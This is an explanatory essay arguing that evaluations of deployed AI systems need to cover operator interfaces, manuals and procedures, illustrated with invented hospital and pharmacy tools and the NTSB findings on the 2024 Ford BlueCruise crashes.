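# Including Operator Interfaces and Documentation in the Evaluation of Deployed AI Systems

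## What surrounds the model in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software, screens, written instructions and settings through which people use it. Evaluators usually run the model on a benchmark, a collection of cases with known answers, and report how often its outputs are right. But people using the system respond to more than the model's outputs. After a nurse sees an alert, a driver hears a chime, or an intelligence analyst reads a summary, what they do next also depends on the layout of the screen, what they read in the manual and remember from training, and their employer's procedures. This raises the question of whether an evaluation should cover these surroundings as well as the model, and how to test them.

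Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors engineering, also called usability engineering, which studies how people interact with technology and how design affects what they do. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), nonbinding guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines many of the field's terms. Other fields often use different words for the same things.

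### An invented hospital tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that warns ward staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Every fifteen minutes, the tool reads the latest pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results from the patient's electronic record. It uses them to compute a score between 0 and 100 for the risk that the patient will need intensive care within twelve hours. The tool and its numbers are invented.

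| Part | In the hospital tool | Who decides on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained formula that turns measurements into a risk score | The company that built it |
| Alert threshold | A score of 60, at which an alert appears | The company sets the default, the hospital can change it |
| Screen | A list of patients at the nurses' station, with red markers and an "Acknowledge" button | The company |
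| Manual | Forty pages on what the score means, which patients the tool does not suit and what to do when data are missing | The company |
| Training | A half-hour session for new staff | The hospital, using the company's slides |
| Escalation procedure | A nurse examines the patient for fifteen minutes and calls a doctor if the findings are abnormal | The hospital |
| Staff | The nurses on the shift and the doctor on call | The hospital |

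Changing one part of the system can disrupt the others. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold from 60 to 40 to miss fewer patients. The model stays the same, but a night shift now brings fifteen alerts instead of four, and the examinations that the procedure prescribes take three and three-quarter hours of nursing time instead of one. The manual's statement that about one alert in three concerns a patient who will need intensive care is probably no longer true.

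### Names for the parts and the people

The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The *AI system* is the model together with the software, interface, instructions and settings through which people use it. Regulators make a similar distinction. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses "model" only for the mathematical construct and "AI-enabled device" for the whole device. A recital of the EU's AI Act gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become an AI system. The European Commission typically counts AI agents as AI systems because they usually have some form of interface.

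A third term, *system under test*, comes from testing and means everything whose behaviour an evaluation result describes, in a stated version and configuration. The label "model 2.3, threshold 60, March screen layout, third edition of the manual" identifies that system much more precisely than "model 2.3" alone. *Evaluate*, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government agencies, describes formal testing as the phase in which the system under test has a formal version and the results decide whether it goes into use. The agency adds that a purchased system may need installing in its new surroundings before formal testing can start, and that a system that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour while keeping the same version number. How much of the table above belongs in the system under test is a separate, contested question.

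The *developer* is the organisation that builds the AI system and supplies its instructions. The *deployer*, here the hospital, puts the system to use and sets the local procedures. The *operator* is the person who runs, supervises or acts on the system, so the nurse and the doctor on call are operators and the patient is not. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "operator" instead covers developers, deployers, importers and distributors, and excludes the nurse. The Act calls the developer the "provider", and FDA calls the nurse the "user".

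The *user interface* is every point where the operator and the system exchange information or control, including displays, alerts and settings. FDA's definition is broader than everyday usage. It also covers packaging, labeling, training and the logic by which alarms and controls operate, so a half-hour training session for new staff counts as part of the interface.

*Instructions for use* are the written or on-screen material that tells operators what the system does, where it fails and how to use it. US medical regulation calls much of this "labeling", a term that includes operating manuals. According to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, FDA wants the labeling for AI devices to state that the device uses AI and to describe its inputs and outputs, its performance and all its known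 limitations, at a reading level that suits the intended user. In the 2016 guidance, however, FDA prefers changing the design to changing the labeling or training in most cases, because a manual may not be at hand when someone needs it and training depends on memory.

The *operating procedure* is the prescribed sequence of human and machine steps for using the system. In the hospital, it is the escalation procedure. The nearest military term is "concept of employment". The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, treats AI-enabled systems as closely coupled with their concept of employment, and says test results should reach the people who write that concept as well as the engineers.

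### What operators expect, and how far they rely on it

An operator's *mental model* is their working idea of what the system will do in a given situation. People build it from whatever is available, such as experience with older equipment, a colleague's advice or the wording on a button. In an example from FDA, users who have learned on mechanical dials that a turn in one direction raises the flow of a liquid will expect the same of an electronic dial. If the designers have reversed the direction, errors become more likely, even though the dial works and the users' expectation is reasonable.

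The hospital's tool checks the record every fifteen minutes, and the record holds only what staff have entered. A nurse who sees a clock ticking in the corner of the screen concludes that the tool monitors every patient continuously. If a patient's last blood pressure reading is four hours old, the score is also four hours old, but it still appears in white, which reassures the nurse.

*Overreliance* is depending on the system more than its performance in the situation warrants. A nurse may be right to rely on the tool in a general medical ward but wrong to rely on it in a maternity ward if the developer trained the model on no pregnant patients. Overreliance often comes from a faulty mental model, but not always. A nurse with twelve patients at four in the morning may know that the tool misses some cases and still skip a round because the screen shows no red. Staff can also rely on the system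 too little. After enough false alarms, they may ignore alerts that deserve attention.

### Use error, misuse and model fault

A *use error* is an act or omission by the operator that leads to a result the developer did not intend and the operator did not expect. FDA's definition also requires that the result caused or could cause harm and was not due solely to a device failure. Unlike "user error", the term leaves open whether the operator is to blame.

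For example, a nurse presses an "Acknowledge" button to record that she has seen an alert. The button also suppresses further alerts for that patient for eight hours, which the developer explains on page 22 of the manual. When the patient worsens at midnight, no alert appears. The software worked as designed and the nurse used the button as its label suggested, but the outcome surprised both her and the developer.

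Deliberate misuse differs in what the operator knows. If the hospital published the share of alerts that each ward acknowledges within five minutes, a nurse who understands the button perfectly might press it for every alert, without looking at a patient, to protect the ward's figure. Medical standards call this "abnormal use". The International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, *Medical devices* (2020), defines it as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the interface. Examples include reckless use and sabotage. Under this definition, "normal use" includes use errors as well as correct use, which may strike some readers as counterintuitive, as the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, notes.

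Well-meaning users also improvise. A consultant might use the score to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, although it wasn't designed for that. This use is deliberate but not reckless, and a developer could have foreseen it. The EU's AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the FDA recommends that manufacturers assess it as far as they can and warn of it in the labeling.

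The fault can lie in the model. For example, a patient who takes beta-blockers, drugs that keep the pulse low, might bleed internally with hardly any rise in his pulse. Because the model has learned to treat a racing pulse as the main sign of trouble, it returns a score of 22 and no alert appears. Every nurse followed the procedure and read the screen correctly.

All three stories could produce the same entry in the hospital's incident log, "patient deteriorated, no response to alert system", but they call for different remedies. The model fault calls for new training data or a warning about beta-blockers, the use error calls for a different button, and the misuse calls for a different target or a conversation with the ward manager. An incident can also have more than one cause. If the developer knew about beta-blockers but mentioned them only in a footnote to the manual, both the model and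 the instructions are at fault for the missed bleed. FDA's condition that device failure not be the *sole* cause allows for such cases.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether it serves its users in their setting. The US medical-device rule long required design verification to "confirm that the design output meets the design input requirements". Hoste, Feng and Wiyor quote this requirement in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the slides of an FDA webinar. The Digital Medicine Society's *Human factors considerations* defines validation briefly as conformance to defined user needs. Both definitions come from an older text, which the international quality standard ISO 13485 replaces, as the Johner Institute explains. The newer standard keeps the distinction.

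The developer verifies the hospital tool by entering a score of 60 and timing how long the red marker takes to appear. Validating it means finding out whether nurses on an ordinary night shift notice the marker, understand it and reach the patient in time. The "Acknowledge" button would pass verification but fail validation, because the specification itself is wrong. Military testers make a roughly similar distinction. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing in the US Air Force verifies that a system meets its technical specifications, while operational testing concentrates on tactics and operating concepts.

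The main way to validate the interface is the *usability validation test*, a final test in which representative operators perform critical tasks with the finished interface and instructions. The FDA calls this "human factors validation testing" and counts it as part of design validation. A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or left out, such as responding to an alert.

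Machine-learning engineers, however, use "validation" to mean checking a model on held-out data while they are still tuning it. The AI Act follows this usage in its definition of "validation data". FDA does not, and Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* highlights FDA's request that companies use the regulatory meaning. A brochure that describes the hospital tool as "validated on 200,000 patients" may therefore be accurate without indicating whether the tool was tested with nurses.

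A benchmark score has the same limitation. Suppose the model reaches an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC, a common measure for risk scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold does not affect it. If the hospital set the threshold at 101, it would receive no alerts, but the AUROC would still be 0.85.

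Even a measure taken at the right threshold covers only the first link of a chain. Of 100 patients who will deteriorate, let the model flag 80. Let nurses notice and correctly read 70% of those alerts in time, and let the procedure bring a doctor to 90% of the patients concerned. Then

80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 50

patients get timely help through the tool. A better model that flags 88 would raise the figure to about 55. A better screen, which lifts the 70% to 90%, would raise it to about 65. The numbers prove nothing about real hospitals, where either change might be the harder one to make. They do show why a benchmark can verify a requirement on the model, if the specification contains one, and still neither verify nor validate the system as a whole.

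### Documentation for operators and documentation for auditors

Much of the documentation that AI developers write is not for the people who operate their systems. A *model card* is a short, structured summary of a model, typically covering its purpose, training data and measured performance. A *technical file* is the larger body of design records, risk analyses and test reports that a developer uses to show a regulator it has done the required work. Auditors, regulators and purchasing departments read these documents at a desk, while a nurse operating the system reads a manual, a warning on the screen or a laminated card by the telephone, often with a patient waiting.

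The AI Act distinguishes the two by defining instructions for use as information for the deployer and naming technical documentation separately. FDA's list of submission documents, reproduced in FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, likewise separates labeling from the risk management file and the software description. But a document's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, FDA also recommends including a model card in the labeling of AI devices, and a card written for that purpose, in words a nurse can use, is operator documentation.

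The two kinds of documentation can also differ in quality. The developer's technical file might carefully analyze how often the model misses patients on beta-blockers, while the operator's manual doesn't mention these patients. An auditor reading the file would find the limitation properly recorded, but the nurse using the system would have no way of knowing about it. An evaluation of the deployed system therefore has to examine the operator's documentation.

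## Should the interface, instructions and procedures count as part of the system under test?

Whether a test needs to cover the interface, the instructions for use and the operating procedure depends on what people want to conclude from its result. A laboratory choosing between two models may only want to know which one ranks patients better. A hospital wants to know whether its patients will get help in time. The argument for including the surroundings concerns the hospital's question:

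1. An evaluation of a deployed AI system supports a claim about results in use.
2. Results in use depend on what operators do.
3. What operators do depends on the interface, the instructions and the operating procedure.
4. A result that leaves these out therefore does not support the claim.

### How far the premises hold

Many evaluations make no claim about use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines the evaluated subject as whatever the capability claim is about. It also asks evaluators to state the version, the settings and the access method, which might be an assistant's ordinary interface or an API (the channel through which other software queries a model). By that rule, a research paper that reports an AUROC of 0.85 needs to test only the model. The case for also testing the interface, instructions and procedures begins to apply when a brochure turns that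 figure into a claim about use, such as "finds deteriorating patients early". Safety results can be turned into claims about use in the same way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe in deployment, and recommends assessments that include human behaviour.

Operators affect results whenever a person acts on the system's output, as the nurses do with the hospital tool. If a spam filter deletes messages and nobody looks at them, there is effectively no operator, and testing the software alone may be enough. The user of a general-purpose assistant affects the result twice, by writing the question and by reading the answer.

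An interface can change how people operate a system. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a method for finding hazards in complex systems, describes brake pedals that broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight downward pitch that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. An engineer testing the pedals alone would not have found the cause. For AI, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which framing and communication influenced how much people relied on a system. These examples don't show how large the effect is in a particular product, but researchers can measure it by comparing a model alone with people using it.

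A missing test is not evidence that a system fails, and a developer can sometimes fill the gap by showing that the differences between the tested arrangement and the real one don't matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing tried something like this with the 737 MAX-8. The company argued to regulators that a new subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the MAX-8, pilots did not hear about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem was not AI, but evaluators of an AI system would make the same mistake if they assumed a component would work because it had worked elsewhere, with other instructions and other crews.

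### A calculation with an invented pharmacy tool

Suppose a model checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Let *s* be the share of dangerous prescriptions that it flags, *a* the probability that a pharmacist acts on a true flag, and *c* the probability that a pharmacist catches a dangerous prescription that the model missed. The share of dangerous prescriptions that someone handles in time is then

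s·a + (1 − s)·c

In the first design, the warning names both drugs and the pharmacist has to choose what to do. The manual states that the tool misses about one dangerous combination in twenty. In the second design, the largest button on the warning reads "Dismiss", and the manual states that "every prescription is screened". This is true in the sense that each prescription passes through the model, but pharmacists take it to mean that an unflagged prescription is safe, and they largely stop checking.

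| Design | s | a | c | Share handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning, frank manual | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 93.3% |
| Warning that invites dismissal, misleading manual | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 76.5% |
| The same warning and manual with a better model | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 79.3% |

The third design handles a share of dangerous prescriptions 14 percentage points lower than the first does, but a benchmark of the model alone would rank it above the other two, which would both score 95%. Even a perfect model would not close the gap, because with s = 1 the share the third design handles would equal *a*, or 80%. With the first design's screen and manual, a model that flagged only 55% of dangerous prescriptions would do about as well as the 99% model does with the second design's.

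The formula also shows how much of the loss comes from each part. If the screen affects only *a* and the manual only *c*, then at s = 0.95 the bad screen accounts for a loss of about 14 points and the bad manual for 2.5. With a weaker model that flags 70%, the screen would account for 10.5 points and the manual for 15. A developer therefore needs to know how good the model is to tell which to repair first.

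These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out false alarms, which take up pharmacists' time. It also treats *a* and *c* as fixed, although both probably change with the model. A pharmacist who almost never sees the tool miss anything has less reason to keep looking, so *c* may fall as *s* rises. In that case the third row is too optimistic, and evaluators need to measure *a* and *c* again to predict a new model's effect.

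### How Singapore's AI safety institute tests systems

Official guidance has begun to move from testing models to testing systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) begins by noting that people use AI through applications built on models. A model's high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that an application built on it is fit to deploy, because the model may fail once developers connect it to an organisation's data, filters and multi-step tasks. The risks also change with the application. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent, which acts as well as answers, might pay the wrong refund.

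The institute sets out a process adapted from a testing kit by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Evaluators first decide which risks apply and how much testing they justify. They then build a test environment that reproduces the live system's tools, filters and memory, and assemble test cases that resemble its real work. For a medical documentation system, these would be clinician–patient summaries instead of multiple-choice questions. Evaluators score both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and read the logs to find out why failures happened. Some failures are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and developers have to fix those and test again. Monitoring continues after release because the system's behaviour may shift as its integrations and users change.

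This is a much fuller test than a benchmark, but it treats only software as part of the system. The listed parts are the model, document retrieval, input and output filters, tools, planning and cooperating agents, with no screen, manual or staff procedure. Experts write and grade the test cases, and the test inputs imitate different types of user, but nobody works with the outputs as a pharmacist would. In the formula above, the institute's method gives a better value of *s*, one for the whole application, but doesn't measure *a* or *c*. That omission matters a great deal for a tool that advises a pharmacist, though little for an agent that issues refunds by itself.

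In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) set a similar boundary. They assess a model as a component of a larger system, but their assessment covers security weaknesses, performance gaps and deliberate attacks, so testing "the system" often means testing more software.

Even within that boundary, one piece of the institute's advice is open to question. The institute says evaluators should reach the system as its users do, "such as via API", but most chatbot users type into a website or an app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for ChatGPT. They put 401 questions from a bias benchmark and a safety benchmark to the website and to the API version of the same model, with and without web search, three times each. Without search, the website's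 answers were less accurate on both benchmarks. The differences were small, around two or three percentage points, and one of them reversed with search on. The website and the API also often cited different sources, and a question refused in one setting was often answered in another. The researchers tested one product, logged out, with single questions and no human participants, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other systems. The study does show that evaluators can't simply use API results in place of results from the interface.

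### Objections and replies

Deployers change what developers have tested. A hospital that moves the alert threshold from 60 to 40, or puts the warning on a second tab, no longer runs the system that the developer evaluated. Hospitals also use models on new kinds of patients, and developers still test those models. A developer can likewise test the default arrangement, describe it and state which changes call for a new test, and the hospital can then test its own version. The Digital Transformation Agency already asks for more thorough regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) because small changes to test data or parameters can have significant effects in an AI system. The same policy could cover screens and procedures. However, a rural clinic with two nurses can alter its settings as easily as a large hospital but has nobody to run the test.

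Tests with people are slow. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, but finding twenty pharmacists may take weeks, and by then there may be a new model. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that tests involving users, tools or other agents cost more and are difficult to reproduce, particularly for small research groups. They propose matching the cost and realism of the test to the claim. For the pharmacy tool, that could mean testing with pharmacists again when the warning, the manual or the pattern of model errors changes, and using automated tests for everything else.

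Repeatability also separates software tests from tests with human operators less than it seems to. Software alone can need many repetitions, though they are far cheaper. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran AI agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations per task, with no human operators. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. Skipping the human test also doesn't remove the human part of the result. Reading the benchmark score of 95% as the share of dangerous prescriptions handled means assuming, in effect, that pharmacists act on every true flag and catch nothing else (a = 1 and c = 0).

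A combined score doesn't show which part failed. If the pharmacy learns only that staff handled 76.5% of dangerous prescriptions, it can't tell whether to replace the model, the warning or the manual. This is a good reason to record *s*, *a* and *c* separately, but it doesn't justify leaving two of them out. Singapore AISI recommends testing components for the same purpose, for example to find out whether private data leaks when an agent uses a tool or when it writes its answer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a grading scheme with a separate item for end-user guidance. Assessors grade both the planning of the guidance and the result, on a scale from no guidance to comprehensive guidance. The scale mainly rewards coverage, so a long manual that nobody understands could still score well. A separate grade helps locate a fault, but evaluators still need to measure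 what people do.

The objection that researchers and buyers need model tests to compare models is right. Two hospitals with the same tool will get different results if one has more nurses on at night, and a ranking of models that changed with the nursing rota would be useless. Singapore AISI concedes that results for systems are hard to compare across deployments, and calls for shared reporting standards. Xuan and colleagues want to keep tests with fixed questions and standalone answers because their results are comparable, and to supplement them where interaction is part of the capability being tested. But a buyer usually compares products rather than models. The ranking by *s* matches the ranking by prescriptions handled when the screens, manuals and staff are the same, but in the pharmacy example the two rankings differ because they aren't.

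If the manual counts as part of the system, a developer may use it to excuse a bad design. Instead of renaming the "Acknowledge" button that silences alerts for eight hours, the company could add a warning to page 22 and claim that the system now includes a safeguard. A reviewer with a checklist would find the warning and give credit for it, but in a test with nurses it would count only if they read it, remembered it and acted on it at midnight. The objection is therefore strong when evaluators only inspect documents. Kroll and colleagues make a related complaint about documentation practices that organisations adopt as rituals, without checking whether they lead to safer outcomes.

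The agent experiments offer a loose analogy. Wiedmann and colleagues found that prompting agents to verify their answers hardly changed how they did so, while giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. This resembles FDA's preference for changing a design over changing its labeling. But the information the agents received also affected their scores more than the size of the model or the time allowed, which seems to support better manuals. Agents receive their instructions at the start of every task, whereas a nurse may have read the manual only once, some time ago. Without a test on nurses, neither finding is much evidence about how they would behave.

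### Where to draw the boundary

If the manual counts as part of the system, it is hard to see what should be excluded. Kroll and colleagues deliberately define an AI system broadly, including user interfaces, review and approval processes, procurement, incentives, cultural practices, and political and economic forces. This definition may be useful for investigating an accident, but testers cannot vary the economy to see how it affects an alert tool.

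In safety engineering, Leveson and Thomas treat a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and they say its boundary should include the parts that designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear power plant, for example, can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Because the wind still affects who gets hurt, the analysis includes it as part of the environment.

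Security evaluation offers a precedent for including documentation without including everything around the product. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines the target of evaluation as software, firmware or hardware, "possibly accompanied by guidance", and excludes users and the rest of the operational environment. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, says manuals are evaluated because they help prevent incidents caused by users misunderstanding or misusing a product. Common Criteria leaves most personnel and procedural controls to the people who approve the product for use in a particular organisation. That boundary is too narrow for a hospital alert, whose value depends on the escalation procedure, unless the hospital assesses those controls.

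For deployed AI, control has to be divided between the developer and the deployer, so the boundary depends on who is making the claim. A workable rule is to include a component when it meets three conditions:

- The organisation making the claim supplies the component or controls it.
- A change to the component could plausibly alter how operators perform a critical task.
- Evaluators can fix the component in a stated version.

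Anything that affects critical tasks but fails on control or version belongs to the environment. Evaluators should describe it and, where they can, test under several versions of it. Some cases are harder than others:

| Item | Developer's test | Hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's advertising | Inside, if operators see it | Inside, if the hospital passes it on to staff |
| A tutorial by an unconnected third party | Environment, unless the developer recommends it | Inside, if the hospital uses it for training |
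| A ward's own cheat sheet | Environment, though the developer can expect such sheets | Inside |
| Operators' habits | Environment | Environment, though the hospital can influence them |

Advertising is hard to classify because it isn't part of the product but can change what users expect of it. If nurses read on a staff-room poster that the tool "never sleeps", they may expect continuous monitoring, and a test whose participants have never seen the poster will miss that effect. If only the purchasing department sees the advertisement, evaluators can leave it out of the system under test and check its claims against the results.

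A tutorial by a stranger may reach more operators than the official manual, and may describe a version that is two years old. The developer can't control such tutorials and shouldn't have to answer for them, but it can watch for common errors and correct them in its own material. The ward's cheat sheet meets all three conditions for the hospital, which can date it and test it. If nurses keep writing cheat sheets because the manual has forty pages, the developer also has evidence of a fault in the manual, which is inside its own boundary.

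Habits are the hardest case for the rule. Nobody can freeze a nurse's habits in version 2, but they may affect the result more than any document. Recruiting nurses who bring their usual habits to the test solves part of the problem, but not for habits that the product itself creates, such as pressing "Dismiss" without reading after three months of false alarms. An afternoon's test will probably miss those, however carefully evaluators draw the boundary.

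### Model only, whole system only, or layers

Testing only the model is quick, repeatable and cheap enough to cover many thousands of cases. It suits research and initial product selection. It can't support a claim about how the system performs in use unless there is no operator or there is other evidence of what operators do.

At the other end, evaluators could test only the complete system with its people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) provides the theoretical case, counting operators, protocols and work instructions among a system's parts and holding that only the behaviour of all the components together, in their environment, can determine whether the system is safe. Even Kroll and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of relying on component tests, say good component results are necessary for responsible design, though not enough to establish safety.

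Rare errors are another reason to keep model tests. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and the model misses 5% of those. Evaluators would have to follow about 400,000 prescriptions to see how pharmacists handle 20 missed cases in ordinary work. They could plant dangerous prescriptions in a shorter test, but pharmacists who meet one every ten minutes will be more alert than usual, and the measured *c* will probably be too high. A model test on old records can estimate *s* without either problem.

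Layered testing combines the two. Evaluators test the model on many recorded cases, then the assembled software, then operators performing critical tasks with the finished interface and instructions. They continue to monitor results after release. Several existing schemes use similar layers. The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes tests of single units, of their integration, of the whole system and of systems working together. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, separates the model, the integrated system and the environment, which includes users and the institutional setting. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes an earlier proposal with layers for capabilities, human interaction and effects on society. The US military also has guidance on human systems integration, the fitting of equipment to the people who operate it.

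A test with pharmacists needs a realistic mixture of correct flags, false flags and misses, based on the errors found in the model test. If the model never makes a mistake, evaluators learn nothing about *c*, and they may overestimate *a*, since participants have no false alarms to make them doubtful. Because the results depend on this mixture, a new model with different errors can make the old human results unreliable, even if the screen hasn't changed.

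Layered testing handles most of the objections better than either alternative. It still allows models to be compared, shows where a failure lies and limits the number of slow human tests. Its weakness is that a developer can stop after the first layer and let readers assume the other layers were tested too. This is harder to do unnoticed if the developer has to state what was and wasn't tested. For the pharmacy tool, the statement might read: "We tested model 4.1 with the June warning screen and the second edition of the manual. The users were hospital pharmacists on day shifts, handling prescriptions for adults. We did not test night shifts, children's doses or local cheat sheets." A children's hospital that reads this will know it has to run its own test.

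## How misleading documentation causes operator error

A mistake in a manual does no harm until someone acts on it, or sees no reason to act because of it. The path from text to error has four steps:

1. The text, or its silence on some point, helps to form the operator's mental model.
2. From that mental model, the operator expects the system to do something in a particular situation.
3. The operator acts on the expectation, or does nothing because of it.
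4. The system behaves differently, and the operator is not ready for it.

Suppose the manual for the hospital's alert tool says it "monitors patients continuously", but the tool reads the record only every fifteen minutes. A nurse who has read the manual expects an alert whenever a patient suddenly gets worse. At ten past two, one of her patients looks pale. No alert has appeared, so she finishes giving out medicines before she checks his blood pressure, which nobody has measured since midnight.

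Any step between the manual's false claim and the delay might not have happened. The nurse might have skipped that page, heard from a colleague that the claim is wrong, or examined the patient anyway. To show that the manual caused the delay, an investigator needs evidence for every step, including the two that happen in the nurse's mind.

### Kinds of documentation fault

The hospital tool can illustrate the main faults:

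| Fault | What the nurse can read | What she wrongly expects |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about beta-blockers | A low score means that a patient on beta-blockers is stable |
| False statement | "Monitors patients continuously" | An alert within seconds of any change |
| Vagueness | "Do not rely on old data" | A score based on four-hour-old readings is recent enough |
| Outdated text | "One alert in three concerns a patient who will need intensive care", written before the hospital lowered the threshold | More of the alerts are real than is now the case |
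| Conflict with advertising | A manual that tells her to keep up her rounds, and a poster that promises the tool "never sleeps" | The tool can replace a round |
| Correct text that nobody reads | Page 22, on how "Acknowledge" silences alerts for eight hours | Further alerts for the same patient |

Omissions in documentation are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Readers fill the gap with whatever seems reasonable, so an omission is most dangerous when the system does something a reasonable person would not guess. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to what goes wrong after developers finish an AI system, lists the omission of new flight software from the pilots' manual among the causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

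Vague text can easily pass a review. "Do not rely on old data" is correct, but a nurse can't tell from it whether four-hour-old data is too old. Rewriting helps when text is vague, but not when it is correct and nobody reads it. In that case, the developer has to put the information where operators will see it, or change the system so that operators no longer need it.

### The BlueCruise crashes of 2024

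BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation system, steers and controls the car's speed, and on certain mapped highways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Drivers still have to watch the road and take over when the system fails. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, and three people died. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contains the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

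| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Stationary vehicles | A Honda CR-V in the center lane | A Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius in the left lane |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
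| State of the Ford driver | Distracted, likely by the navigation display | Impaired by alcohol and likely using a phone |
| Braking or steering before impact | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |

BlueCruise leaves the car's speed to its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* puts the limit at 62 mph, the figure Ford gave the National Highway Traffic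 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety. Both cars were traveling well above 65 mph.

Ford's owner's manual did not mention this exception. It warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" and that drivers must keep their eyes on the road. The car also had a separate automatic emergency braking system. According to the NTSB's summary of the manual, this system detects vehicles ahead, moving or stationary, at speeds up to the car's maximum. Ford cautioned about vehicles without tail lights at night, but not specifically about stationary ones. After the crashes, Ford representatives told investigators that they would not expect current emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A careful reader of the manual could therefore have concluded that either system might stop the car behind a stationary vehicle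 at 75 mph, even though the driver could not count on either one in those conditions.

Driving the car would probably have strengthened that belief. On a highway, the car ahead usually slows before it stops, so Ford's sensors have already detected it moving. The exception then doesn't apply, and the cruise control can brake. At lower speeds, the cruise control can also brake for cars that have never moved. A driver may see the car stop behind other vehicles hundreds of times without encountering the exception. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, and it had covered 11,970 miles. Unless somebody told him about the exception, he was unlikely to learn of it safely.

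The NTSB nevertheless did not name the manual as a cause of either crash. It determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane were contributing factors. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, overreliance and misuse. The driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise were contributing factors. None of the report's twenty findings concerns the manual, and neither recommendation to Ford involves changing it.

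The board also stated that lack of familiarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. In its view, a manual or a dealer's demonstration only begins a driver's understanding, which then changes with use. Drivers who see the system handle an empty, straight road learn to rely on it on such roads. The board said that expecting drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking while choosing their speed "is not an effective safety strategy". Because warnings against inattention have had limited effect, the board prefers designs that keep the driver involved, such as steering shared between driver and car.

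This is a strong but inconclusive reason not to blame the manual. Someone can know a car well without knowing about an exception that its manual leaves out. The board doesn't separate these two kinds of knowledge when it discusses familiarity. Its investigators also couldn't ask the San Antonio driver what he had expected, because he declined, through his attorney, to be interviewed.

### What would show that better text would have helped

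Clearer documentation would have helped the San Antonio driver only if he expected the car to brake for a stationary vehicle, and would have read a sentence correcting this, remembered it that night, and watched the road more closely as a result. There is little evidence about any of these conditions. He told police that he "saw a black thing", and told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road but might have glanced at the navigation screen. He may have had no particular belief about stationary vehicles and assumed that the lane was empty.

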